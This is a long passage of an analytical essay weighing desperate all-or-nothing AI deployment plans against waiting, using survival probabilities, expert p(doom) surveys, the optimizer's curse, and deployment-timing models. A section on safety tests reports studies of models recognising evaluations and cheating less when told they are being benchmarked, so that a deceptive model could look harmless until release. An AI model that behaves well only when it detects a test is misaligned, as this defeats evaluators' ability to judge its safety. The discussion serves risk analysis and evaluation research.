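If q in the benign case is 80% or more, deploying loses nothing there, so it is better at any m below 100%. A larger gain in the bad case also strengthens the pessimist's case for deploying. In the original example, if the plan raised survival from 1% to 11% instead of 3%, the break-even m would be 25%. The 6.25% figure therefore depends on the numbers in that example, and anyone using the method has to say why the pessimistic model might be wrong as well as how likely that is.

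### Routes to survival that nobody has listed

People tend to estimate s by listing ways humanity might survive and judging each to be unlikely. They might give 0.4% to a treaty, 0.4% to a breakthrough in alignment and 0.2% to a long stall in AI progress, for a total of 1%. This assigns zero probability to every route they didn't list. If humanity has a 5% chance of surviving in some other way, s is 6%.

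An all-or-nothing plan also eliminates those unlisted routes to survival. If s is really 6%, a plan with a q of 5% lowers humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Its advocates would see a four-point gain, because they left those routes out and estimated s at 1%.

MIRI's own history includes a surprise of this kind, since an international halt, which it had once largely set aside, became its main hope.

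Readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* raised the same problem. One objected that Magic players know their "outs", the cards that could still win them the game, whereas people facing AI do not know all of theirs. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. The reader added that a terrible plan looks rational when people assume that no better approach exists, which they can do just by forgetting to ask.

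The post's author replied that, if Yudkowsky is right, the problem is that humanity has no way out. The author added that constant warnings that every plan will fail might discourage people from looking for good ones, and had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation for that reason. The first reader partly agreed but argued that it is much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. A post that inspired many good plans could therefore still do harm if it persuaded a few people that a reckless one was necessary.

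Another reader made a point that closely fits the two-model calculation. One of a losing player's remaining chances to win may be that the next few turns go less badly than feared. In that case, most desperate strategies are worse than ordinary good play, because they sacrifice the position the player would need if the fear proved exaggerated.

There are surely unlisted routes to doom as well as to survival, and an estimate should allow for both. But when s is 1%, unlisted routes to doom can lower it by at most one percentage point, while unlisted routes to survival can raise it by many. A list of known routes is therefore a poor basis for an estimate that has to be accurate to within a few points, though this doesn't prove that s is high.

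### What experts and forecasters estimate

Published estimates of doom give some idea of how unusual near-certainty is. The largest survey, from 2023, went to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2024 repeat with results still to come, and the most recent comparison, from November 2026, uses the 2023 answers.

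| Who gave estimates | Date | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | Median 25%, mean 34%; range 5% to 95% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, any cause | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
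| Experts on a forecasting panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Same question as the AI researchers | Median 10%; middle 90% of models from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The figures for safety leaders come from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, whose respondents were attending a summit on existential risk. The Metaculus figures come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), and the panel's forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The threshold in the panel's forecasts is far below extinction, but it would not count a future in which AI permanently took control without killing many people.

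In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked language models the researchers' question. The models' agreement adds little because their answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier polls, so they should not count as 241 independent opinions.

The estimate depends heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the researchers' survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers partly to people having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

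Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%, and that of Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, is above 80%. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, gives 46%. Two founders of modern AI who now warn of its dangers give lower figures, with Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%.

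*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects figures that some researchers at AI companies gave in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That figure therefore cannot be used as s for a world in which governments slow AI down.

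With the numbers in the original two-model example, deploying beats waiting only for people whose all-things-considered probability of doom by default is above about 94%. Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky are above that threshold. Hendrycks's "above 80%" could fall on either side, since an estimate of exactly 80% would imply an m of about 24%, well into the range where waiting wins. The middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers went no higher than 70%. At most a few of the 59 safety leaders can have been above the threshold, because only nine answered 70% or more and the highest answer was 95%.

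The spread of opinion does not determine m, because a minority can be right. Pessimists also have a reason to discount the AI researchers' estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That objection hardly applies to the safety leaders, whose median estimate was still only 25%.

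Their survey also has selection problems. Its organisers say the sample probably leans toward people who already consider the risks serious, which would make the estimates too high. In the discussion below it, one critic said the summit's attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and another named MIRI's circle among the groups outside the summit's main cluster. If people nearly certain of doom stayed away or weren't invited, the estimates may be too low.

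Even a heavily discounted survey can change the decision. Suppose a pessimist starts with an s of 1% and gives the safety leaders' median a weight of only 7%. That median is a 25% chance of doom, which leaves a 75% chance of survival, so the pessimist's new s is 0.93 × 1% + 0.07 × 75%, or about 6.2%. In the original example, that is just high enough to make waiting the better choice.

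## Why a long shot's chance of success tends to be overestimated

An estimate of q can be as wrong as an estimate of s, and the direction of its error is more predictable. People who want a desperate plan think of several, estimate how likely each is to work, and propose the one that looks best. That plan is probably better than most of the others, but they have probably overestimated its chances.

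Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option that looks best tends to be overestimated even when the estimates are unbiased (right on average). Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options whose errors happened to be upward, so the person choosing should expect some disappointment.

A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post explaining the paper, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first estimate is exact, at 50 coins. The other nine have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so someone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

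The disappointment grows with the number of options. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With thirty options, the average is about two. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction* (2007) fixed a mistake in the simulation. When three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

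### The best-looking of ten plans

Suppose a group must pick one of ten all-or-nothing plans. Mistakes about small chances tend to multiply or divide the odds, so natural-log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the easiest scale to use. A 50% chance has log odds of 0, a 5% chance has about −2.9, and a 0.67% chance has −5. Suppose also that the true log odds of such plans average −5, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the group's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. A typical error then multiplies or divides the odds by about seven.

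1. The estimates vary more than the plans do, because they combine real differences with errors. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24.
2. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking plan therefore has estimated log odds of about −5 + 1.54 × 2.24 = −1.56, which is a 17% chance.
3. Only part of that lead is real. The real differences account for 1²/(1² + 2²), or one fifth, of the variance in the estimates, so the group should keep one fifth of the plan's lead of 3.44 over the average.
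4. The corrected log odds are −5 + 0.2 × 3.44 = −4.31, which is about 1.3%. This is the median, so the plan's true chance is as likely to be above it as below.
5. Uncertainty remains, with a standard deviation of √0.8, or about 0.89. Averaging over it gives about 1.9%, because a plan that beats the median gains more percentage points than an equally unlucky one loses.

q should be the average. If s is 3%, the plan seemed to make survival almost six times as likely, but it lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point. The plan would have had to look about 69% likely to succeed for its corrected average to reach 3%.

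The next table varies the size of the errors and leaves everything else as it was.

| Standard deviation of the errors | How likely the best of ten looks | Corrected median | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 17% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 47% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

As estimates become less accurate, the plan with the highest estimated chance of success looks better but is actually worse. A high estimate is therefore little reason for confidence in a field where nobody can estimate well.

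Picking the best-looking plan still makes sense, because a plan picked at random from the ten would have an average chance of only about 1.1%. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their order, but it does change how the best-looking plan compares with waiting. The estimate of s also has errors, but nobody chose it from a list because it was high. If s is 1%, the plan is still better than waiting, with a corrected chance of 1.9%.

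Steps 3 to 5 use Smith and Winkler's remedy, "disciplined skepticism", which starts from what such options are usually worth and gives a new estimate only as much weight as its reliability deserves. In the discussion of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader objected that it isn't obvious what to start from. That is a serious difficulty here, since nobody has a record of past pivotal acts. If the plans' true log odds averaged −3 (about a 5% chance) instead of −5, the best-looking plan would have a corrected average of about 12% and would easily beat an s of 3%. Another reader pointed out that the curse matters less when the options really differ widely. So an advocate of a long shot can accept all of the mathematics and still argue that the starting point is too pessimistic, but they then have to defend a view about plans of this kind in general, not only the merits of their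 own.

### The case against betting on a scheme

Yudkowsky made a less mathematical case against trusting such plans in his "death with dignity" post of April 2022. The post was ostensibly a joke, but according to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he had said basically the same things on other days. He used "dignity" to mean improving humanity's log odds of survival, however poor they were.

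In the post, an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and proposes to act as if it will work, because otherwise everyone is dead. Yudkowsky rejects this. The questioner then argues from expected value that if humanity survives only in the worlds where the scheme works, those must be the only worlds that matter.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that surviving worlds contain people who faced their bad odds honestly, kept working, and were in a position to benefit when something unexpectedly went right. Such luck does happen, but it is much less likely to be the particular luck that someone's plan requires.

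This reply works against people who pretend that their scheme will succeed. It is weaker against the careful version of the long-shot argument, which gives the plan a 4% chance and never assumes more. Someone who compares 4% with 1% has not left reality, provided both figures are honest. Yudkowsky's other reasons concern whether they are. He argues that people make one convenient assumption after another, that plans which look promising in an untested field hardly ever work, and that desperate schemes usually do harm.

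### One assumption after another

Yudkowsky writes that each time people meet an unpleasant fact, they say they may as well assume it is false, since otherwise they are doomed. He adds that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it "exactly one" time.

Suppose a plan needs five assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true. The chance that all the assumptions so far are true falls from 30% with one to 9% with two, 2.7% with three, 0.81% with four and 0.24% with five. Even if the plan is certain to work when all five are true, it is worse than waiting if s is 1%. Someone who has lost track of how many assumptions there are may still give the plan a 30% chance, because each new assumption seemed no less likely than the last.

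The arithmetic doesn't limit a plan to exactly one such assumption, though. If s is 1%, a plan could rest on three and still come out ahead. The limit is better understood as a rule of thumb for people who lose track of how many assumptions they have made.

However, Yudkowsky himself distrusts multiplying chances in this way. The short explainer *multiple stage fallacy* takes its example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at the later ones should rise. People also overlook ways of skipping a stage and are reluctant to give any stage a very high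 probability, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look impossible.

The same criticism applies to the five assumptions. They may all depend on one underlying fact, such as whether alignment is easier than it looks. If the first has a 30% chance and each of the others has a 70% chance once the earlier ones hold, the total is 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7.2%. That is about thirty times the previous figure and higher than an s of 3%. Critics who split either a long shot or the argument for doom into steps have to ask how the steps are related before multiplying their probabilities.

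*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that must go right in any future where humanity survives. Its author thinks it is legitimate to pick one of the necessary things and work on it, even if the others will probably not come together in time. The same optimism is much more dangerous when deploying an AI, because someone who relies on five assumptions and is wrong about one may lose everything, while a researcher whose work fails loses some effort.

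### From 40% to zero

Yudkowsky writes that if a scheme in a complicated, untested field seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, its chance in real life is 0%. If it seems even to him that the scheme should definitely work, he writes, it may have about a 50% chance.

He does give reasons for a large discount. Advanced AI is scientifically unprecedented, the target is small, developers cannot fully test the system beforehand, and some forces work against them. He compares the field to rocket prototyping and computer security, where a mistaken theory rarely makes things go better than planned. These are good reasons to cut a 40% estimate. But he offers no data on how such estimates turn out, and he doesn't show why the estimate should fall to zero rather than, say, 5%.

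His two figures fit together fairly well. If "definitely" means 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, a fall to 50% divides the odds by 99. Dividing the odds of a 40% chance by 99 gives a chance of about 0.7%. Similarly, in the model of ten plans, a plan that looked 40% likely to work would have a corrected average of about 2.4%. Both results are close enough to zero for most purposes, but the long-shot argument is about chances of this size. A plan with a 2.4% chance is better than an s of 1% but worse than an s of 3%.

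The same discount may apply to the alternatives, since a worldwide halt to AI development would also be complicated and unprecedented, with powerful companies and governments working against it. In the earlier example, a treaty had a 10% chance, which brought s to about 11%, and the rival plan had a q of 4%. Dividing the treaty's odds by 99 cuts its chance to about 0.1% and s to 1.1%. Dividing the plan's odds by 99 cuts q to 0.04%, so waiting still wins. A discount that falls equally on everything cannot reverse the order of two options. Deployment wins only if the discount is applied to the treaty alone, and applying it to the plan alone exaggerates the advantage of waiting.

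There are reasons to discount a deployment's estimated chances more heavily than a treaty's. Governments have negotiated and enforced arms-control agreements before, whereas nobody has carried out a pivotal act with an AI, so estimates of a treaty's chances are probably more accurate. A treaty can also fail in stages, giving people time to repair it. And s includes every other route to survival, which no single overconfident planner has chosen. But treaty estimates still need some discount, because someone who compares twenty treaty proposals and quotes the chances of the most promising one has the same problem as the group with ten plans.

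### Who proposes desperate schemes

Yudkowsky says that harebrained schemes are usually harmful, partly because of who invents them. He argues that the sort of person who devises an unworkable plan then dismisses objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway. If he is right, the plans people propose are worse than those they could have proposed, and an outsider who hears that defence should lower q. Such schemes also take money and people away from work that would help if humanity got lucky.

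He offers no count of schemes to support "usually". In the discussion of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, its author suggested that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, as with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But this offers little reassurance about an AI company, which might have the skill to build a dangerous system and the same confidence in its own reasoning.

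Yudkowsky also refuses to break moral rules for a plan that will not work: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He allows that there might be an argument about it if the world were going to be saved. His refusal depends on the estimated chance of success, so someone who trusts a q of 4% could reply that 4% is not failure, but they would need more than a first impression to support that figure.

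### What a passed safety test adds

A developer might try to get that support by testing the AI. Suppose that 1% of the systems it could build for the task are safe, and that safe systems always pass the test while unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 10,000 systems, all 100 safe ones pass, and so do 1,980 of the 9,900 unsafe ones. Of the 2,080 systems that pass, 100 are safe, so a pass raises the chance of safety from 1% to about 4.8%.

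In odds form, Bayes' rule (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two pass rates. Here the odds that the system is safe go from 1:99 to 5:99. A system that passes is still about 95% likely to be unsafe, even though the test catches four out of five unsafe systems.

That may be enough for the long-shot argument. If a safe system is certain to carry out the plan and an unsafe one is certain to cause doom, the test has raised q from 1% to 4.8%, which is higher than an s of 3%. q would still exceed s as long as fewer than about 33% of unsafe systems passed the test.

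More tests add little reassurance if some unsafe systems can pass all of them. If each test caught 80% of unsafe systems independently of the others, three passes would raise the chance of safety to about 56%. But suppose half of the unsafe systems recognise tests and behave well in all of them, while the rest still pass each test 20% of the time. One pass then raises the chance to only 1.7%, and three passes raise it to 2%, because the extra tests remove only the unsafe systems that can't fake good behaviour.

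### Tests that models recognise

Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The classifier also correctly identified existing safety tests as tests.

Models have become better at recognizing tests, and this ability has become harder to see from outside. In UK government testing described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work with OpenAI, reports that some alignment training at least doubled the rate at which a model showed awareness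 of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models said they were being tested, with little effect on what they did. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the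 stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

These results count against the fear that every model behaves better when it is being tested, but they don't make a pass much more informative. If safe systems also fail some tests because they misread the purpose, the ratio of safe to unsafe pass rates falls. If safe systems pass 60% of the time and unsafe ones still pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance of safety from 1% to 2.9%, which no longer exceeds an s of 3%. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also behave badly because it detects a simulation and concludes that its actions have no consequences.

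Newer evidence shows the more worrying pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But if unsafe systems passed 93% of the time, as Fable 5.2 did after reading that line, a single pass would raise the chance of safety from 1% to less than 1.1%.

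The AI in a long-shot plan would have to be far more capable than the models in most of these studies, so the older, reassuring results may not carry over to it. Evaluators can examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests. After researchers adjusted its internal activity, the model behaved during a test as it did with real users. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could otherwise appear harmless until its release.

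OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that the company also watches its models in actual use. That avoids the artificiality of a test, but a developer planning a pivotal act can watch the AI only in safer work beforehand. The developer would see how the AI behaves with the power to kill everyone only after deploying it.

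## Waiting as a decision that can be revised

The rule q > s leaves out the possibility of waiting now and deploying later, perhaps with a safer system.

Suppose that an all-or-nothing plan has a 5% chance of success today and will have an 8% chance in a year's time. Let h be the chance that doom arrives during the year. Deploying now gives humanity a 5% chance. Deploying in a year gives it 8% × (1 − h), because humanity has to get through the year first. Waiting is therefore better when

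h < 1 − 5/8 = **37.5%**.

Someone who is almost certain of doom if nobody ever carries out the plan should still wait, unless they think the chance of doom within the next twelve months is above 37.5%.

A plan with good odds leaves much less room for delay. If its chance of success will rise from 50% to 53%, the limit is 5.7%, and if it will rise from 95% to 98%, the limit is 3.1%. The gain is three points each time, but three points add 60% to a 5% chance and only 6% to a 50% chance. The long-shot argument also depends on ratios, since a 4% plan is preferred to a 1% default because it makes survival four times as likely. People who would gamble on a poor plan because the odds are so low should therefore also be willing to risk waiting for a better one.

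### Doom eventually and doom this year

The default survival probability s doesn't show when doom would arrive. The table assumes a 99% chance that doom arrives within some period, at a constant yearly rate.

| Period in which doom is 99% likely | Chance of doom in the first year | Plan rising from 5% to 8% | Plan rising from 50% to 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | Deploy | Deploy |
| 10 years | 37% | Wait (narrowly) | Deploy |
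| 20 years | 21% | Wait | Deploy |
| 100 years | 4.5% | Wait | Wait |

Few published estimates of the risk of doom are high enough to rule out delaying the long shot by a year. Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left. A 50% chance of doom over ten years is about 7% a year. Marcus Williams's reported figure of 70% within three years, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, is about 33% a year.

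The yearly risk may not be constant, though. If doom comes from the first superintelligence, the risk may stay low until someone is close to building one and then jump. Waiting would then be the better choice for several years, until the jump. The estimate of h must also include anything during the year that makes later doom unavoidable, such as the escape of a dangerous system, even if everyone is still alive at the end of the year.

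The comparison also doesn't justify waiting forever. Suppose the plan's chance of success rises by three percentage points every year and the chance of doom is 25% a year. Deploying now gives a 5% chance of survival, deploying after one year gives 6%, after two years 6.2%, and after three years 5.9%. Two years is the best delay on these figures, but nobody has to commit to it in advance. If research stalls after the first year, people can deploy then, and if a treaty makes the default much safer, they can drop the plan.

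The 8% is only a forecast, and people who favour delay can be as optimistic about next year's research as planners are about their plans. If the plan's chance of success next year is really 5.5%, the limit on h falls from 37.5% to 9%.

### Binder's model

Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to switch on a superintelligence applies the same comparison to every possible date. Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives until time t without deploying, and let p(t) be the chance that a system deployed then is aligned. An aligned system secures humanity's future, and a misaligned one causes extinction. The background hazard λ is the yearly rate of doom while people wait.

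1. In each short interval, humanity's chance of having survived so far shrinks in proportion to λ, so S′ = −λS. (The prime means the rate of change over time.)
2. If people deploy at time t, humanity's overall chance is S(t)p(t), since it must survive until then and the system must also be aligned.
3. By the product rule, that overall chance changes at the rate S′p + Sp′, which equals Sp(p′/p − λ).
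4. S and p are both positive, so the overall chance rises with delay exactly when **p′/p > λ**.

People should therefore wait while the chance of success, p, is growing proportionally faster than doom is arriving (p′/p > λ), and deploy when the two rates become equal. Because p is at most 1, p′/p is at least p′. So if λ is 2% a year, waiting is always worthwhile while p is rising by more than two percentage points a year.

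To find how much risk is worth taking, Binder assumes that deployment risk falls exponentially. Let r be the chance that the deployed system is misaligned, so r = 1 − p, and let γ be the rate at which research reduces it. Then p′ = γr, and at the best time to deploy γr/(1 − r) = λ. Solving for r gives

**r = λ/(γ + λ)**.

This is the greatest deployment risk worth taking. If the current risk is higher, people should wait for it to fall. The table sets γ at 10% a year. Its last two columns apply the model to a long shot with a 5% chance of success today.

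| Background hazard (λ) | Chance of doom within a year | Greatest risk worth taking | Best delay for the long shot | Survival with that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1% | 46 years | 95% |
| 1% a year | 1% | 9% | 23 years | 72% |
| 10% a year | 9.5% | 50% | 6.4 years | 26% |
| 100% a year | 63% | 91% | 5 months | 5.9% |

(A hazard of 100% a year doesn't make doom certain within the year, because λ is a continuous rate.)

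Binder used the values in the first row and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But deploying a long-shot system today, with a 95% risk, would be justified only if λ were at least 190% a year, which means an 85% chance of doom within the next twelve months.

The model's λ also depends on whose survival is being considered. A government that fears a nuclear attack may care mainly about its own country, so it would use a higher λ than humanity as a whole and accept a larger risk. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire if it made a system safe enough that such a government might deploy it, but not safe enough for everyone else.

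### How fast safety improves

The long delays in the table depend heavily on the assumption that risk falls exponentially. If a 95% risk falls by 10% a year, the chance of success rises from 5% to 14% in the first year, which is very fast progress for a field in which pessimists think almost nothing works.

Suppose instead that research raises the *odds* of success by 10% a year, so that a 5% chance becomes only about 5.5% after a year. The greatest risk worth taking is then λ/0.1. When λ is small, this is almost the same as before, at 1% for a hazard of 0.1% a year and 10% for a hazard of 1% a year. When λ is 10% a year, however, it is best to deploy the long shot immediately, whereas in Binder's version it is best to wait more than six years. So a pessimist who thinks doom is coming soon and research is slow can consistently reject the delay. If λ is only 1% a year, waiting is still far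 better even with slow progress, because a 51-year delay raises the chance of survival from 5% to 54%.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. He concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it adds less than about 1% to the other risks. His figures justify a slightly higher limit. If a plan's chance of success improves from 50% to 51% in a year, the limit is about 2%, because a background catastrophe makes no difference in the half of cases where the deployment would have failed anyway. For a long shot that improved from 5% to 6%, the limit would be about 17%.

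McAleese also shows that little of the hazard comes from nature. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or roughly 0.0001% a year. A case for hurrying therefore has to rest on dangers that people create, including AI systems built by others.

In Binder's model, the background hazard doesn't depend on how advanced AI has become. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, allows it to grow as the technology improves. He considers a leading developer during the last stage before AI dominates top human experts, and asks what a month's pause in development would do. The pause reduces total risk when

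m × A > w,

where m is the proportion by which a month of safety research cuts all later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the present systems running. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure.

Gan takes most of his numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start cuts this to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the 40% figure, so his result is not evidence that pauses work. He acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity.

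His results on timing are more informative. At the beginning, what developers learn during a month's pause prevents about fifty times as much hazard as the month's exposure adds. The advantage shrinks as AI improves, and shortly before the end of the sixteenth month, pausing starts to do more harm than good. By then the existing systems are dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. If developers also stop dedicated safety research during the pause, it becomes harmful about a month earlier.

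These dates depend on the scenario. Gan finds that the best time to start a year's pause is just over nine months in, if stronger models make safety research more productive and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to later systems. Bostrom, who counts years of life instead of survival, also often favours a brief pause just before full deployment.

Learning is more valuable in Gan's formula when the outlook is bleak, because the total hazard, A, is larger. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.4, and a 95% chance to about 3.0. Someone who expects a 95% chance should therefore value a month of equally productive research more than twice as much as someone who expects 75%. A pessimist who wants to deploy immediately must argue that research is unproductive or that the present systems are already very dangerous, and a low chance of survival doesn't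 establish either claim.

### Whether any gamble eventually beats waiting

Binder remarks that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually deploy a superintelligence, however dangerous it is. With that risk always present, extinction is certain if they wait forever, and any chance of survival is better than none.

The reasoning is correct, but "eventually" can be a long time. If the plan's chance of success today is p and the annual hazard rate from waiting is λ, the best delay cannot be longer than ln(1/p)/λ years, because after that humanity's chance of having survived is less than p. For a 5% plan, the limit is about 30 years at a hazard of 10% a year and about 3,000 years at 0.1%. People who accept that they must eventually gamble can still use that time to improve the odds.

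The conclusion also fails if people can keep reducing the hazard. If the total hazard over all future time is X, humanity's chance of survival is e^(−X). That chance is zero if the hazard stays constant, because the total is then infinite, but it is above zero if the hazard falls fast enough to keep the total finite. The table starts with a hazard of 10% a year and assumes that nobody ever deploys.

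| Rate at which the hazard falls | Total hazard (X) | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | Infinite | 0% |
| 2% a year | 5 | 0.7% |
| 3.3% a year | 3 | 5% |
| 5% a year | 2 | 14% |
| 10% a year | 1 | 37% |

In the first two rows, carrying out a 5% plan now is better than never deploying. It breaks even in the third row and is worse in the last two. So the argument from constant risk needs evidence that the danger is high today and that it will persist. A treaty that lasted and grew stronger would make that second premise false, but merely holding the danger steady would not.

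Economists have asked whether halting technological progress in general is safe. They distinguish state risk, which comes from staying in a dangerous situation, from transition risk, which comes from leaving it. The risk of nuclear war is a state risk and accumulates each year. Switching on the first superintelligence carries a transition risk, which people face once. In Binder's model, λ measures the state risk and r the transition risk.

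Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much research on this trade-off assumes that stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping all progress leaves people exposed to it. In an earlier draft (2024), they show mathematically that if risk depends only on the level of technology, permanent stagnation makes a catastrophe certain. They imagine returning the world to its 1924 condition. The danger might be lower at first, but humanity would have to get through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions it would presumably fail.

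Faster progress helps in that model because people spend less time at each dangerous level. As people grow wealthier, they may also be willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard rises and then falls. In one simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The leap would do more harm than good if it carried much more than a 1% chance of doom, so this result does not support a deployment with a 95% risk.

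When the danger comes from the transition itself, the 2024 draft finds no general advantage in speed. If each new discovery carries a fixed risk, making the same discoveries sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If trying several at once is more dangerous than trying them one at a time, going faster can increase the total risk. If all the risk comes from developing new technology, complete stagnation is safest.

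2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper for business executives, concludes that pausing merely lengthens people's exposure to danger, but that doesn't follow for a pause in AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result on state risk concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology together. According to the 2024 draft, holding back one dangerous technology while advancing its defences may work better. A pause on superintelligence during which alignment research continues is an attempt to do this.

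### Option value

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the plan never improves, because people may learn whether it is good. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for decisions about natural areas. In the simplest version, a government can develop a piece of land now, which it cannot undo, or preserve it and decide again later, when it will know more about the benefits. A calculation that uses only today's average estimates undervalues preservation, because it leaves out the government's freedom to respond to what it learns. Economists call the missing amount option value.

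Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $300 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price goes up is worth $386. A firm that builds today therefore gives up the freedom to decide later, which is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

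Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, option value is the average result of choosing after the facts are known minus the average result of the best single choice made beforehand.

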